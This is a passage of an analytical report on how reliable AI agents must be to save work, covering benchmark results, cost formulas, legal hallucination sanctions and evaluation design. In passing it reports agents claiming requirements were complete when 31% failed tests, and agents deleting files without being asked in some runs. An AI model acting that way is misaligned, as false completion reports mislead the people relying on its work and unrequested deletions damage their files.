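That model is now old, and METR itself did the reviewing. For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three projects to review 296 changes written by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems with automatic tests. METR also included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each change.

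The maintainers accepted only 68% of those 47, so some of their rejections must reflect differences of opinion. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code that passed the tests.

Only some of these rejections concern unstated requirements. Maintainers objected to wordy code and to code that ignored the project's conventions, but they also found ordinary mistakes that the tests missed, in changes that either broke other parts of the program or did not fix the problem. METR also warns against treating the result as a limit on what AI can do, because the agents had one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after feedback. Better instructions might remove many of the complaints about style.

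Missing context can also make an automatic test unfairly strict. OpenAI points out that people wrote the problem descriptions in open-source projects for other people, often as part of a long discussion, and that the tests may accept only the solution that discussion produced. An agent can then fail for not meeting a requirement that was missing from its instructions. Tests rarely rejected valid code in METR's sample, where maintainers reviewed failed code for 27 problems and found valid code for only one.

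Some unwritten standards concern what a client should be told. In an example from *DAYJOB* (2026), a tax-work test made by the data company Surge AI, a client named Anna asked whether to sell her condo in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly concluded that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It did not mention that she would lose the break if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027, which a good accountant would have told her without being asked.

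### Agents that must find out what to do

Some tests place the agent in a simulated company and leave it to gather the context it needs. An early one, *TheAgentCompany* from 2025, gave agents internal websites, code and simulated coworkers, and the best agent completed 30% of the tasks. Newer tests rely more on what coworkers know.

In SWE-CoWork, an agent joins a software company with 26 simulated colleagues and receives a handoff note of about 200 words. *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article on a German AI news site, reports that the requirements for each assignment are spread across six colleagues on average. The agent has to ask for these requirements, resolve contradictions, write the code and hand it over. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra passed nearly two-thirds of the individual tests but completed only seven and eight of the 101 assignments,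 respectively.

Xuan found that Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the person responsible but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. Agents often failed to ask again when a colleague put off answering. They also left some requirements unfinished after learning about them, and 31% of the requirements they reported as complete failed their tests.

These later failures help explain why full instructions did not raise the number of completed assignments. An agent that no longer has to ask questions can still forget one item on a long list, which is enough to fail the assignment. Missing information clearly lowered the share of tests passed, but it explains little of the low completion rate.

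*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tests whether an agent can get through a full day of office work. Each of its 56 simulated companies has nine business systems, a handbook and 15 colleagues, and each workday lasts nine simulated hours. The agent handles routine duties while coordinating a cross-department project, parts of which only its colleagues can do. New events keep arriving, so it has to work out its obligations and change its priorities. Software checks the outcomes, and the agent passes only if it meets every required responsibility and does nothing prohibited.

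Claude Fable 5.2 passed 69.6% of the workdays, or 39 of the 56. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 55.4%, and 13 of the 18 models passed fewer than 20%. Some recent models can therefore find and follow a lot of context without a complete brief, but many others tested at the same time could not.

Fable 5.2's result is also well above its 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, where the client supplies all of the instructions, so gathering context is evidently not always harder than doing the work. But ORGWorld's rules are written in a handbook, and software can check whether an agent followed them. Software cannot judge a floor plan or an animation as a client would, and ORGWorld offers little evidence about how well agents meet unwritten standards.

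*AutoBuddy* (2026) places agents in one employee's simulated workspace, with mail, chat, a calendar and files, but doesn't even tell them which tasks need doing, so they must discover that themselves.

### Access, questions and learning on the job

Developers and employers can supply missing context in several ways, and each works for a different kind of gap.

Better access helps when the information already exists somewhere the agent can't reach, such as a personnel database or a shared drive. Given access, a strong model can sometimes work without instructions. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Fable 5.2 to turn a small programmable keyboard into a game console. Mollick knew of no public instructions for this. The model learned to control the device's lights and joystick by studying the code of two existing apps for it, then made six games. But access alone is not enough.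 The agents in Hua and Lian's study could open all of the evidence, but for more than a quarter of the criteria, they did not read what they needed.

Asking questions helps when a colleague knows something that no file records. If the library's codebook had no footnote about the swapped questions, whoever ran the fieldwork could still explain the change. The agent would first have to suspect a problem, ask the right person, and then keep asking until it got a full answer. Opus 5.5 was good at choosing the right person but much worse at getting a full answer. In Somerstep and colleagues' tests, the agent also often asked for only some of the missing details before going ahead.

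People recognize some standards only when they see them broken, so neither access nor questions will supply them. Mollick had Fable 5.2 recreate a demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was an accurate but joyless fifteen-week course website with tests, and the next was a childish game in which the user rang bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes after it was pointed out but had not identified any of them itself. Examples don't always help either. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many samples of its house style and still got a cluttered chart.

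People learn such standards by being corrected. A new analyst who is told once that the director dislikes small samples should not need to be told again. An agent that starts every job from scratch will repeat the mistake unless its scaffold saves the correction and retrieves it at the right time.

There is a little evidence that this kind of memory helps. Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work* describes "digital employees" that keep the same identity and role over time. When the company first tested three other agent systems on many tasks at once, their completion rate fell from 16.7% to 8.7% as the load rose from 12 tasks to 46. In tests of CORPGEN's components, learning from experience produced the largest gains. But learning to complete office tasks more often is quite different from learning what a particular director likes.

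### Would a new employee do any better?

A new employee would also fail many of these tests. Someone who had never seen the library's previous fact sheets could easily choose the wrong format, and a programmer new to a project usually gets a list of corrections on a first contribution. When an agent fails for lack of context, the failure may be better evidence about the assignment than about AI. Mollick raises the same difficulty about the literature course, whose faults could come from a difference in taste, an incomplete request or a weakness of the model.

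A fair test of whether agents lack a skill that people have would give both the same instructions, files and chances to ask questions. The experiments with context have not done this. Patwardhan and colleagues compared GPT-5's work from the short requests with the work of experts who knew the job, and Hua and Lian compared agents only with one another. A competent person new to the job might also have missed the evidence among 775 files, or might have found it by asking a colleague, which the agents could not do.

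An employer deciding whether to replace an experienced analyst needs a different comparison, one that includes the analyst's three years of context. The library would lose that context with the analyst, so excluding it for fairness would be misleading. Even a comparison with a newcomer depends on timing. A new employee who matches an agent on the first day may be far ahead after a month of corrections if the agent hasn't retained the corrections it received.

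## How reliable must an agent be before its work saves time or money?

The success rate an agent needs to be worth using depends on how long a person takes to check its work, how long the work takes to redo, and how much a missed error costs. An image generator that fails nine times out of ten can still save a designer hours, because the designer can reject a bad sketch at a glance. A legal research tool that gets 19 out of 20 citations right can cost a lawyer more than it saves if nobody catches the wrong one.

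### Checking and redoing

Suppose the county library's analyst takes four hours to make a fact sheet by hand and one hour to check an agent's draft. If the draft is good enough, the analyst uses it. If not, the analyst discards it and starts from scratch. On average this takes:

expected time = v + (1 − p) × H

Suppose an analyst takes four hours (H) to write a fact sheet by hand and one hour (v) to check an agent's draft. If the analyst accepts a share p of the drafts and redoes the rest by hand, the expected time per fact sheet is v + (1 − p)H. When the analyst accepts half of the drafts, that is 1 + 0.5 × 4, or three hours, which saves one hour per fact sheet.

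The agent saves time once p exceeds v/H, which is 25% here. To halve the time, as the 2023 exposure rubric requires, p must be at least 75%. Both thresholds rise as checking takes longer.

| Time to check a draft of four-hour work | Acceptance rate needed to save any time | Acceptance rate needed to halve the time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 2.5% | 52.5% |
| 1 hour | 25% | 75% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 100% |
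| 3 hours | 75% | Impossible |

If checking takes more than half as long as doing the work, even a perfect agent can't halve the time, because someone still has to check its drafts for errors. A rater who reads only a task statement has little basis for estimating how long checking will take.

The formula overstates the time lost to bad drafts, since people often repair them instead of starting again. If the analyst could fix any bad draft in an hour, the fact sheet would never take more than two hours.

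### Errors that the check misses

So far the analyst has caught every bad draft. Suppose instead that the analyst accepts 80% of drafts, but that 5% of all drafts are wrong and get accepted anyway. One of them has the two swapped questions under the wrong headings, and the library spends 40 hours correcting the published figures and revisiting decisions that relied on them. The formula needs another term, with q for the share of drafts that are wrong but accepted and L for the hours lost each time:

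expected cost = v + (1 − p) × H + q × L

This comes to 1 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.05 × 40, or 3.8 hours, compared with four hours by hand. Without the missed errors it would be 1.8 hours. Missing an error one time in 20 therefore reduces the time saved from 2.2 hours to 0.2.

More checking can save time overall. If a second hour of checking cut the share of drafts with missed errors from 5% to 1%, the analyst would accept 76% of drafts instead of 80%, and the expected time would fall to about 3.4 hours. But the analyst would have to spend that hour comparing the fact sheet with the codebook to find the swapped questions, because rereading the fact sheet won't reveal them.

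A fair comparison must count people's mistakes in the same way as the agent's. If 5% of the analyst's own fact sheets contained an equally serious error, the job would take six hours by hand (4 + 0.05 × 40). With the agent it would take 4.2 hours, which includes the errors the analyst would make in sheets that had to be redone. The agent would then save 30% instead of 5%. Checking time must also be counted for both. If a supervisor spends an hour reviewing every fact sheet, whether the analyst or the agent made it, the agent breaks even at an acceptance rate of 20%.

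Human error rates on office work can be high, so it would be a mistake to assume that the human version is free of errors. In *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave each of 100 office tasks, such as editing documents and slides, to at least two people and to five AI models. Even when they kept only the best human submission for each task, 29% of the tasks scored zero. People averaged 27.8 out of 100 and the best model 17.9. The workers were at junior-assistant level and the scoring was strict, so these figures don't describe experienced professionals.

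### What GDPval's experts would save

Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI used the same reasoning to estimate how much time and money AI would save on GDPval's 220 published tasks. They report that an expert takes 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's version. The expert's time costs $361 for the task and $86 for the review.

The table shows how many times faster the expert would work with each model. A figure below 1 means the model makes the expert slower. The researchers treated a draft as acceptable only if it met their standard in the comparison with a professional's work.

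| Model | Acceptable drafts | Ignoring checks and failures | One try, then redo by hand | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-5 produces a draft 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper than an expert does. When an expert checks the drafts and redoes the bad ones, the work is only 1.12 times faster and 1.18 times cheaper. Most of the apparent gain disappears because a person needs almost two hours to check what the model produced in a few minutes.

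The break-even success rate here is about 28%, since reviewing a draft takes a little over a quarter as long as doing the task. GPT-4o falls well short of it, and o4-mini barely exceeds it. Retrying helps with a model above the threshold but makes things worse with one below it, because each failed draft requires another review. The last column matches the result for an expert who keeps trying until a draft is acceptable, which takes v/p on average. That calculation assumes every attempt has the same chance of success, so it is too optimistic for tasks a model always fails.

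The estimates also depend on how good a draft has to be. Only about 18% of GPT-5's drafts seem to have been unfit for use. An expert who accepted all the others would spend about 185 minutes per task instead of 404, a saving of 54%, compared with 11% in the earlier calculation for the same model. That would meet the rubric's requirement for time but not its requirement for equal quality, because many of the accepted drafts were weaker than the expert's.

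Newer models should save more. GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of its comparisons, which would mean a saving of about 43% if reviews took as long as before. Reviews may also be quicker in practice. The 109-minute review time comes from graders who were new to the task and had to compare several versions, while whoever assigned the work already knows what it should look like. Halving the review time would raise GPT-5's saving from 11% to about 24%.

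However, Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the calculation leaves out the damage from catastrophic mistakes. Nearly 2% of GPT-5's drafts contained one. If reviewers missed half of these mistakes, and each took more than about 80 hours to fix, the extra work would cancel out the 44 minutes that GPT-5 saves per task.

### The same average, different agents

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails at random or always on the same tasks. Suppose two agents each succeed on 80% of attempts. The first has an 80% chance of success on every attempt, whatever the task. The second always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest. If each agent tries every task eight times, the first succeeds all eight times on about 17% of tasks (0.8^8), while the second does so on 80%.

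An employer would have to use these agents differently. The first agent can do almost any task if someone keeps retrying, but any draft might be bad, so someone has to check every one. The second agent's users can learn which tasks to give it and stop checking most of that work, but retrying the other tasks is pointless. It also takes a long time to tell which kind of agent one has, because an agent that fails one time in ten still has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

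Real agents fall between the two invented ones. In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) had eight agents attempt each of 480 banking, consulting and legal tasks eight times. The table compares three of these eight agents with the invented ones.

| Agent | Average success | At least one success in eight | Eight successes in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: fails at random | 80% | Almost 100% | 17% |
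| Invented: fails on the same tasks | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 36.7% | 13.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.4% | 34.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.4% | 37.3% | 6.5% |

Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in all eight attempts on 13% of tasks, in none on 63%, and in some on the remaining 23%. If it had been equally likely to fail on every task, it would have succeeded at least once on 89% of tasks and all eight times on practically none, so most of its failures depended on the task. Still, it succeeded every time on little more than a third of the tasks it completed at least once. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro have the same average success rate, but Opus succeeded every time on about 11 more tasks, while Gemini 3 Pro succeeded at least once on about 16 more.

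*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines whether consistency has improved along with average scores. The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5. Each model attempted each of 165 research questions and 26 customer service cases five times. The researchers scored consistency on each task as (2 × success rate − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. By this measure, the invented agent that fails at random scores 0.36 and the other invented agent scores 1.

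Consistency stayed low for all the models, even though the researchers turned off randomness wherever the settings allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model can find more ways to approach a problem. The researchers also calculated an overall score that combined consistency with how well a model handles changed conditions and how well it identifies answers that are likely to be wrong. This score rose moderately on the customer service cases and hardly at all on the research questions, while accuracy improved much faster.

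An agent would save more time if it could tell when it had failed. If the library's agent could flag exactly the 20% of drafts that are bad, the analyst could use the others unchecked and spend an average of 0.8 hours per fact sheet instead of 1.8. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent how confident it was after every task. Recent models' confidence matched their overall success rates better than older models' did. But the analyst needs an agent to be more confident when it succeeds than when it fails, and this improved only in customer service. On the research questions, some of the newest models were worse at this than earlier ones. The study covers two benchmarks with one scaffold each, so results might differ for other kinds of work.

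Tests from October 2026 still find that agents perform inconsistently. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran five agents on 108 professional tasks, five times each. Depending on the agent, 18% to 46% of the tasks changed category (pass, partial success or fail) across the runs. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of analytical work in several stages, gave agents three attempts at each task. On each case where the right decision was to stop, GPT-6 Astra got either all three attempts right or none. On cases where the agent should have diverted the work, 11 of the 13 agents never got all three right on any task, and running the same agent again would do little to fix failures like these.

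How to make an agent more consistent depends on why its results vary. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines three possible causes: randomness in the model and its environment, ambiguous instructions, and plans that change from one attempt to the next. If the instructions are ambiguous, clearer ones might help more than a better model. Two people given the same ambiguous instructions might also produce different work.

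### Why partial scores overstate usable work

Many tests report the share of grading criteria an agent meets. This is usually much higher than the share of tasks it finishes, and it is easy to misread. Gemini 3 Flash met 39.5% of the criteria in Vidgen and colleagues' test but finished 24.0% of the tasks. A finished task meets all of its criteria, so the unfinished tasks must have met only about 20% of theirs on average.

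The pattern is even clearer in the banking results that *AutoSwarm* (2026) lists for a later version of the same test. GPT-6 Luna averaged 45.5% and finished 38.8% of the tasks, so its failed attempts met only about 11% of their criteria on average. About four in ten reports were finished and most of the others were close to worthless, so the average score does not mean that each report needs about half the work redone. Banking tasks have only about three criteria each, which leaves little room for partial success.

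Work that earns a high partial score can still save no time or money. An analyst who receives a fact sheet that meets nine out of ten criteria doesn't know which one it fails, so has to check all ten. Fixing the failed criterion may also take longer than meeting the other nine did. This is why Epoch AI could give models an average score of 65% and still conclude that it would have sent all the work back.

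Zhou and colleagues tried to bring the score closer to what a user would experience. A file that the user can't open, edit or use scores zero, however much of the task the agent completed. The agent also loses points for damage that someone would have to repair. For example, a spreadsheet might earn 18 of 20 points but lose six because the agent overwrote a column, leaving it with 60%. This scoring penalizes the agent for creating extra work, but it doesn't directly measure how long repairs take.

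### The price of a higher success rate

A company can pay for a more accurate system instead of paying people to check its work. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines this choice for computer vision, where researchers can estimate what each improvement costs. The MIT researchers asked workers how accurate a system would have to be to take over a task that relies on sight, then estimated the cost of building one.

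Svanberg and colleagues estimated that only 23% of the wages companies pay for vision tasks are for work that would be worthwhile to automate. One of their examples is a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. The checks count as exposed to AI, but automating them could save at most about $14,000 a year, far less than a suitable vision system would cost.

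That study compared full automation with no automation. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models companies that can choose any level of accuracy and leave the rest of the work to people. Each improvement in accuracy costs more than the last. The paper estimates that a small system could replace about 80% of the labor needed to sort images into two categories, such as sound and defective parts. With four times as much data, five times as many training steps and a model 20 times larger, that share rose only to 91%. With 500 categories, it rose from 35% to 75%.

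A company that builds its own system will therefore often stop well short of full automation. Li and colleagues estimate that individual companies would automate work worth 10.8% of the pay for vision tasks and would fully automate only 2.4%. The 2024 study's figure of 23% came from a different model, so the drop doesn't mean that automation has become less attractive.

They conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement even in the long run. This fits their results for companies acting alone, but not for shared systems. If one system served every company in the country that needed the same task done, full automation would be cheapest for 95.8% of vision tasks, measured by pay, because the cost of the last few points of accuracy would be spread over many users. Most companies now rent language models from a few developers, which is much closer to the shared case, although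 each company may still have to adapt the model to its own work.

Vision is also a small part of most jobs. *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?*, Krass's MIT article on this research, reports that less than 4% of all US pay is for work that computer vision could profitably automate. It quotes Neil Thompson, who worked on both studies, calling the last mile "a big deal" because a company has to fit many pieces together before a system is useful.

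Li and colleagues set the required accuracy by asking people familiar with each task how often workers get it wrong. This holds AI to the same standard as people, but it ignores how serious the errors are. A baker may miss bruised apples as often as a radiologist misses tumors, but a missed tumor does far more harm. Workers may also underestimate how often they make mistakes, which would set the required accuracy too high and make automation look more expensive than it is.

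### A legal filing

Lawyers who use AI to write court filings face a high cost for missed errors, and courts have begun to quantify it. According to a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), leading legal research tools hallucinated (made things up or got them wrong) 17% to 33% of the time. Newer tools may do better, but a lawyer can't tell from the text which citations are real.

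Suppose a lawyer takes ten hours to write a motion by hand. With an AI draft, the lawyer spends half an hour on a quick read, rejects one draft in ten and writes those motions by hand. The quick read also misses an invented case in one draft in ten. If each miss loses the lawyer 100 hours, the expected time per motion is 0.5 + 1 + 10, or 11.5 hours, which is longer than writing it by hand. Now suppose the lawyer spends three hours looking up every citation, rejects 19.5% of drafts and misses an invented case in only 0.5%. The expected time falls to about 5.5 hours. The drafts are equally reliable in both cases, but with the careful check the lawyer saves almost half the time needed to write the motion by hand.

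One hundred hours of work is a plausible estimate of the loss from a serious error. A New York federal judge ended a case because a lawyer had filed false AI-generated citations, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. At an assumed rate of $400 an hour, that is about 97 hours of work, not counting the lost case.

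Most penalties are much smaller. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material. Many of the entries from spring 2026 record only a warning, and the fines for lawyers are often between $1,000 and $2,500. But in an Alabama case, a lawyer had to pay $17,200 and was referred to the bar, and Georgia's highest court barred a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months.

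The database had about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by October 10, 2026, according to a blog post from the company Vaquill. We can't estimate q in the cost formula from these counts, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers write with AI or how many invented cases go unnoticed.

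Courts hold the people who file a document responsible, whatever tool wrote it. In a Delaware case described in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules. One had received the brief at the last minute and avoided a fine, but still took responsibility for its errors. Several lawyers in Charlotin's database had used specialist legal products, but this did not protect them. Since the lawyer is held responsible for a missed error and the developer usually isn't, the lawyer may need a higher success rate than the developer considers good enough.

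Some of these checks take much less time than others. A lawyer can check in a minute whether a case exists, but has to read it to find out whether it supports the argument. An assistant that invented cases would therefore do less harm to a careful lawyer than one that cited real cases for points they don't support.

### A first-draft image

An agent that fails on 90% of its attempts can still save time if its output is quick to check. Suppose a designer would take two hours to sketch a concept for a poster. An image generator offers alternatives, the designer needs 30 seconds to judge each one, and only one in ten is worth developing. The designer looks at ten images on average to find a usable one, which takes five minutes, or 96% less time than sketching the concept.

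This low success rate is acceptable because the check takes seconds, a new attempt has a fresh chance of success, and a mistake does almost no harm when the designer will redraw the image anyway. But if the client wants to print the image as it is, someone has to check the spelling, dimensions and small details, and a missed error may mean reprinting the poster.

Agents that can act on files and accounts add another risk, because a failed attempt can do damage before anyone checks it. Vidgen and colleagues found that agents deleted files without being asked in 36 of 30,720 runs, or 0.12%. If restoring the files took 40 hours each time, this would add an average of less than three minutes per run. If there were no backup and recovering from the loss took 1,000 hours, it would add more than an hour per run, which is most of the time an expert needs for one of these tasks. In that case, keeping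 a backup would do more to make the agent worth using than raising its success rate by a few percentage points.

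## How should capability evaluations be designed?

To estimate how much work AI can do, researchers need tasks that represent that work and grades that the person receiving the work would agree with. Current tests often fall short on both. Agent benchmarks concentrate on programming, and when the Center for AI Safety tried AI judges on the Remote Labor Index, the judges scored newer models about 2.5 to 3 times too high. To find out how far to trust exposure ratings, researchers would also have to rate a random sample of tasks for exposure and test AI agents on the same tasks.

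### Which work do benchmarks cover?

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) mapped 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, to O*NET. The benchmarks covered 56.5% of job domains and 85.4% of skills, meaning activities such as getting information. These percentages match 13 of O*NET's 23 job families and 35 of its 41 activities, so a family seems to count as covered if it has even one task.

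The number of tasks in each family is much more uneven. Most of the effort goes into computer and mathematical work, which employs 7.6% of US workers. Management receives 1.4% of the benchmark examples, although 88% of its tasks are digital. Architecture and engineering receives 0.7% and legal work 0.3%, although about 70% of the tasks in each are digital. The benchmarks also concentrate on two activities, getting information and working with computers, and largely leave out dealing with other people, which most jobs require.

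GPT-5 did the mapping and agreed with human annotators on about 90% of a 90-example sample. Errors at that rate could change the smallest shares but not the overall concentration on programming.

A large benchmark can still be narrow. WebShop has 12,251 online shopping tasks but covers only 8.7% of job domains, while GDPval covers 47.8% with 220 tasks. Wang and colleagues think benchmark developers favor work that is easy to describe in a prompt and easy to check. That would explain why benchmarks often include debugging but rarely legal strategy.

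### Drawing tasks from a defined population

Researchers can avoid this bias by defining a population of work before they choose tasks. The population could be everything US workers do at a computer, or everything one accounting firm did last year. They would then draw tasks at random, with probability proportional to the hours people spend on each. The agent's success rate on the sample would estimate the share of that working time that goes to tasks it can do.

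Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of programming tasks, 30% of management tasks and 20% of legal tasks. On a benchmark with 90 programming tasks, eight management tasks and two legal tasks, it would score about 75%. If workers spend 30% of their hours on programming, 55% on management and 15% on legal work, the agent would score 43.5% when tasks are weighted by hours. If programming pays $50 an hour, management $60 and legal work $80, it would score 40.5% when they are weighted by pay. Hours are the better weight for estimating how much working time AI could affect, and pay is better for estimating how much money is at stake. O*NET doesn't record how long tasks take, so researchers would have to ask workers.

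Evaluations also need a specific example of each task. GDPval's experts chose which pieces of their own work to turn into tasks, and freelancers chose which past projects to sell to the Remote Labor Index. People may choose examples that are tidy or easy to explain. Asking randomly chosen workers for the most recent example they completed would reduce this problem. Lawyers and managers would often refuse because the material is confidential, and researchers should report how many people refused.

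### Tests that AI writes

Real cases are expensive to collect, so *Self-building benchmarks* (del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler, 2025) used AI to write tests from O*NET's task statements. It started with 2,058 core tasks from 123 occupations in business and finance, computing, and management. Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed the materials and software each task requires. Only 149 tasks, or 7%, could be tested with text alone and no tools.

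For each of these tasks, a model wrote an overview for the examiner, instructions for the candidate, made-up materials such as a data file, a format for the answers, an answer key and a program to score the answers. It then checked that the exam made sense and did not refer to missing images or invented websites. The scoring program also had to give the answer key a score of at least 99%. The researchers discarded exams that kept failing these checks.

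The leading models had median scores of 65% to 79% and did worst on financial calculations and manipulating data. Models released in 2024 averaged 40.5%, and those released in 2025 averaged 66%.

Researchers can easily generate new exams whenever models improve, which also makes it harder for developers to train on the questions. But the model that writes the exam has no more information about the job than a rater does, because both see only a task statement. To reproduce the county library's problem, the model would have to generate a case with two questions swapped and the swap noted only in a footnote. The checks show that an exam is internally consistent, but not that it resembles the job. Researchers could test the resemblance by comparing models' scores on generated and real cases of the same tasks.

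### Saying what a score covers

*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every benchmark publish a one-page record with four fields. The table shows part of the record for a GDPval task and a task from APEX-SWE, a programming benchmark from Mercor.

| Field | What it records | GDPval: grant reviews | APEX-SWE: file upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represented activity | The kind of work | Design | Following a procedure and keeping records |
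| Tested setting | The role, materials and tools | A federal grant manager; the prompt names the regulations but does not include them | A file of users, login details and a running storage service |
| Required work product | What the next person or system needs | A tool for assessing the risk of grant applicants | A working script and an uploaded copy of the user file |
| Evaluated result | What the graders check | Experts compare it with a professional's version; a rubric covers format, topics and citations | The script runs and leaves a correctly formatted, non-empty file in the right place |

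The last two fields often differ. If the assignment or the benchmark's own claims require something that no grader checks, Hua and colleagues call the omission an evaluation gap, and the developers should either add a check or claim less. For example, the GDPval prompt requires a tool that works for all types of applicant, but the public rubric does not check this. If the requirement would come only from the wider workplace, they call the omission a scope boundary. A real grant office would need a record of who approved the tool, but GDPval's developers never claimed to test that. The score is still valid, but it doesn't show that the model could run grant reviews.

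The file-upload task shows how much incomplete tests can miss. The researchers wrote three faulty scripts: one uploaded five made-up users, one uploaded only the first row of the file, and one scrambled the email addresses. All three passed all six of the benchmark's tests. One extra check, comparing the uploaded rows with the original file, caught all three. In 13 of the 25 public tasks of this type, a delivery could alter the source data and still pass, though this doesn't mean that agents altered the data.

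Filling in the record takes some judgment. When a second researcher independently completed it for three benchmark tasks, the two versions fully matched on 7 of the 12 fields. After the group clarified its definitions, a third researcher's version matched on 10.

A report should also say how many tasks the agent never attempted. US export controls interrupted the Remote Labor Index's test of Claude Fable 5 in July 2026 after 218 of the 240 projects, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. The 16.1% that some outlets published therefore corresponds to 35 successes out of 218. The Center for AI Safety also gave a score of 14.6%, which assumes that Fable 5 would have failed all 22 missing projects. If it had completed all of them, the score would have been about 24%. The 15.8% on the center's page matches 38 out of 240, so it presumably includes the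 missing projects.

### Why AI judges overrate new models

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also tested AI judges. It calibrated them on older models' work, then had them grade newer models' work. 新智元 reports that the judges ranked the models roughly correctly but overrated GPT-5.5 nearly threefold and Claude Opus 4.8 about 2.5-fold. By those factors, GPT-5.5 would score just under 19% instead of 6.3%, and Opus 4.8 about 21% instead of 8.3%.

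Judging is difficult because it takes much of the same skill as the work itself. A judge has to open each file in the right professional program, operate the program and decide whether a paying client would accept the result. Agents are weak at these things. For example, a judge that looks only at GPT-5.5's attractive picture of a bathroom will miss the malformed 3D model behind it.

Calibrating the judge on older models probably made the problem worse. Early agents often delivered corrupt or unfinished files, which are easy to reject. A judge calibrated on those failures could easily accept poor work that looks polished.

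AI judges can still reduce the cost of grading if people check a random sample of their verdicts. Suppose a judge accepts 50 of 240 deliveries, for a score of 21%. People regrade 25 of the accepted deliveries and approve nine, so about 18 of the 50 are probably good. They also regrade 38 of the 190 rejected deliveries and approve one, so the judge probably rejected about five good ones. The corrected total is 23 out of 240, or just under 10%, and people have graded only 63 deliveries. The estimate for the rejected group is rough because it depends on a single delivery. Researchers would have to repeat the check for each new model, since the judges' errors differed even between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

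### Rating and testing the same tasks

The MIT study of written answers tested only tasks that GPT-4 had already picked out, so it could not show whether GPT-4's judgment predicts success. A matched design would solve this problem:

1. Draw a random sample of tasks from a defined population, including tasks that seem unsuitable for AI.
2. Have several raters label each task from its description before anyone attempts it. Keep every rater's labels, because models often disagree.
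3. Collect a real case of each task, with its files, from someone who does the job.
4. Have an agent attempt each case five times in the same scaffold. People from the occupation then grade the work without knowing who or what produced it.
5. Give the same case to ten other workers and randomly assign five of them to use AI. Record how long each worker takes in total and how much of that time goes to checking and repairing AI output. Have the same graders judge the finished work.
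6. Compare the results with the labels.

Researchers should assign the cases in the fifth step, because programmers who chose their own tasks for METR's later trial held back those they most wanted to do with AI. Time saved also differs from value gained. METR (2026) surveyed AI users about the two separately, partly because people may use AI for extra tasks that would not otherwise have been worth doing.

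The results in this table are invented. They assume 100 tasks with each label, drawn in proportion to working hours.

| Label | Share of all working hours | AI halves the worker's time | Checking time, as a share of the time by hand | Usable without edits, average run | Usable in all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 15% | 60% of tasks | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| E2 | 35% | 20% of tasks | 35% | 10% | 5% |
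| E0 | 50% | 8% of tasks | 40% | 4% | 1% |

In this example, the ratings are informative because AI halves the time far more often for E1 tasks than for E0 tasks. If the three rates had been about equal, the index would be useless, however well its raters agreed. E2 tasks do badly, apparently because checking alone takes 35% of the original time, which leaves only 15% for everything else if the total is to fall by half.

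To correct an exposure index, researchers would replace the credit that each label receives with the rate they measured. With beta's half credit for E2 tasks, the uncorrected index is 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.35, or 32.5%. The corrected figure is:

0.15 × 60% + 0.35 × 20% + 0.50 × 8% = 20%

With samples of this size, the true figure could plausibly be from 16% to 24%. The same calculation gives 10% for work that AI can do unaided in an average run, and about 5% for work it gets right in all five runs.

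Occupations with the same beta can also have different corrected scores. An occupation with four E1 tasks and six E0 tasks has the same beta as one with eight E2 tasks and two E0 tasks, but if all the tasks take equal time, the first has a corrected score of 0.29 and the second 0.18.

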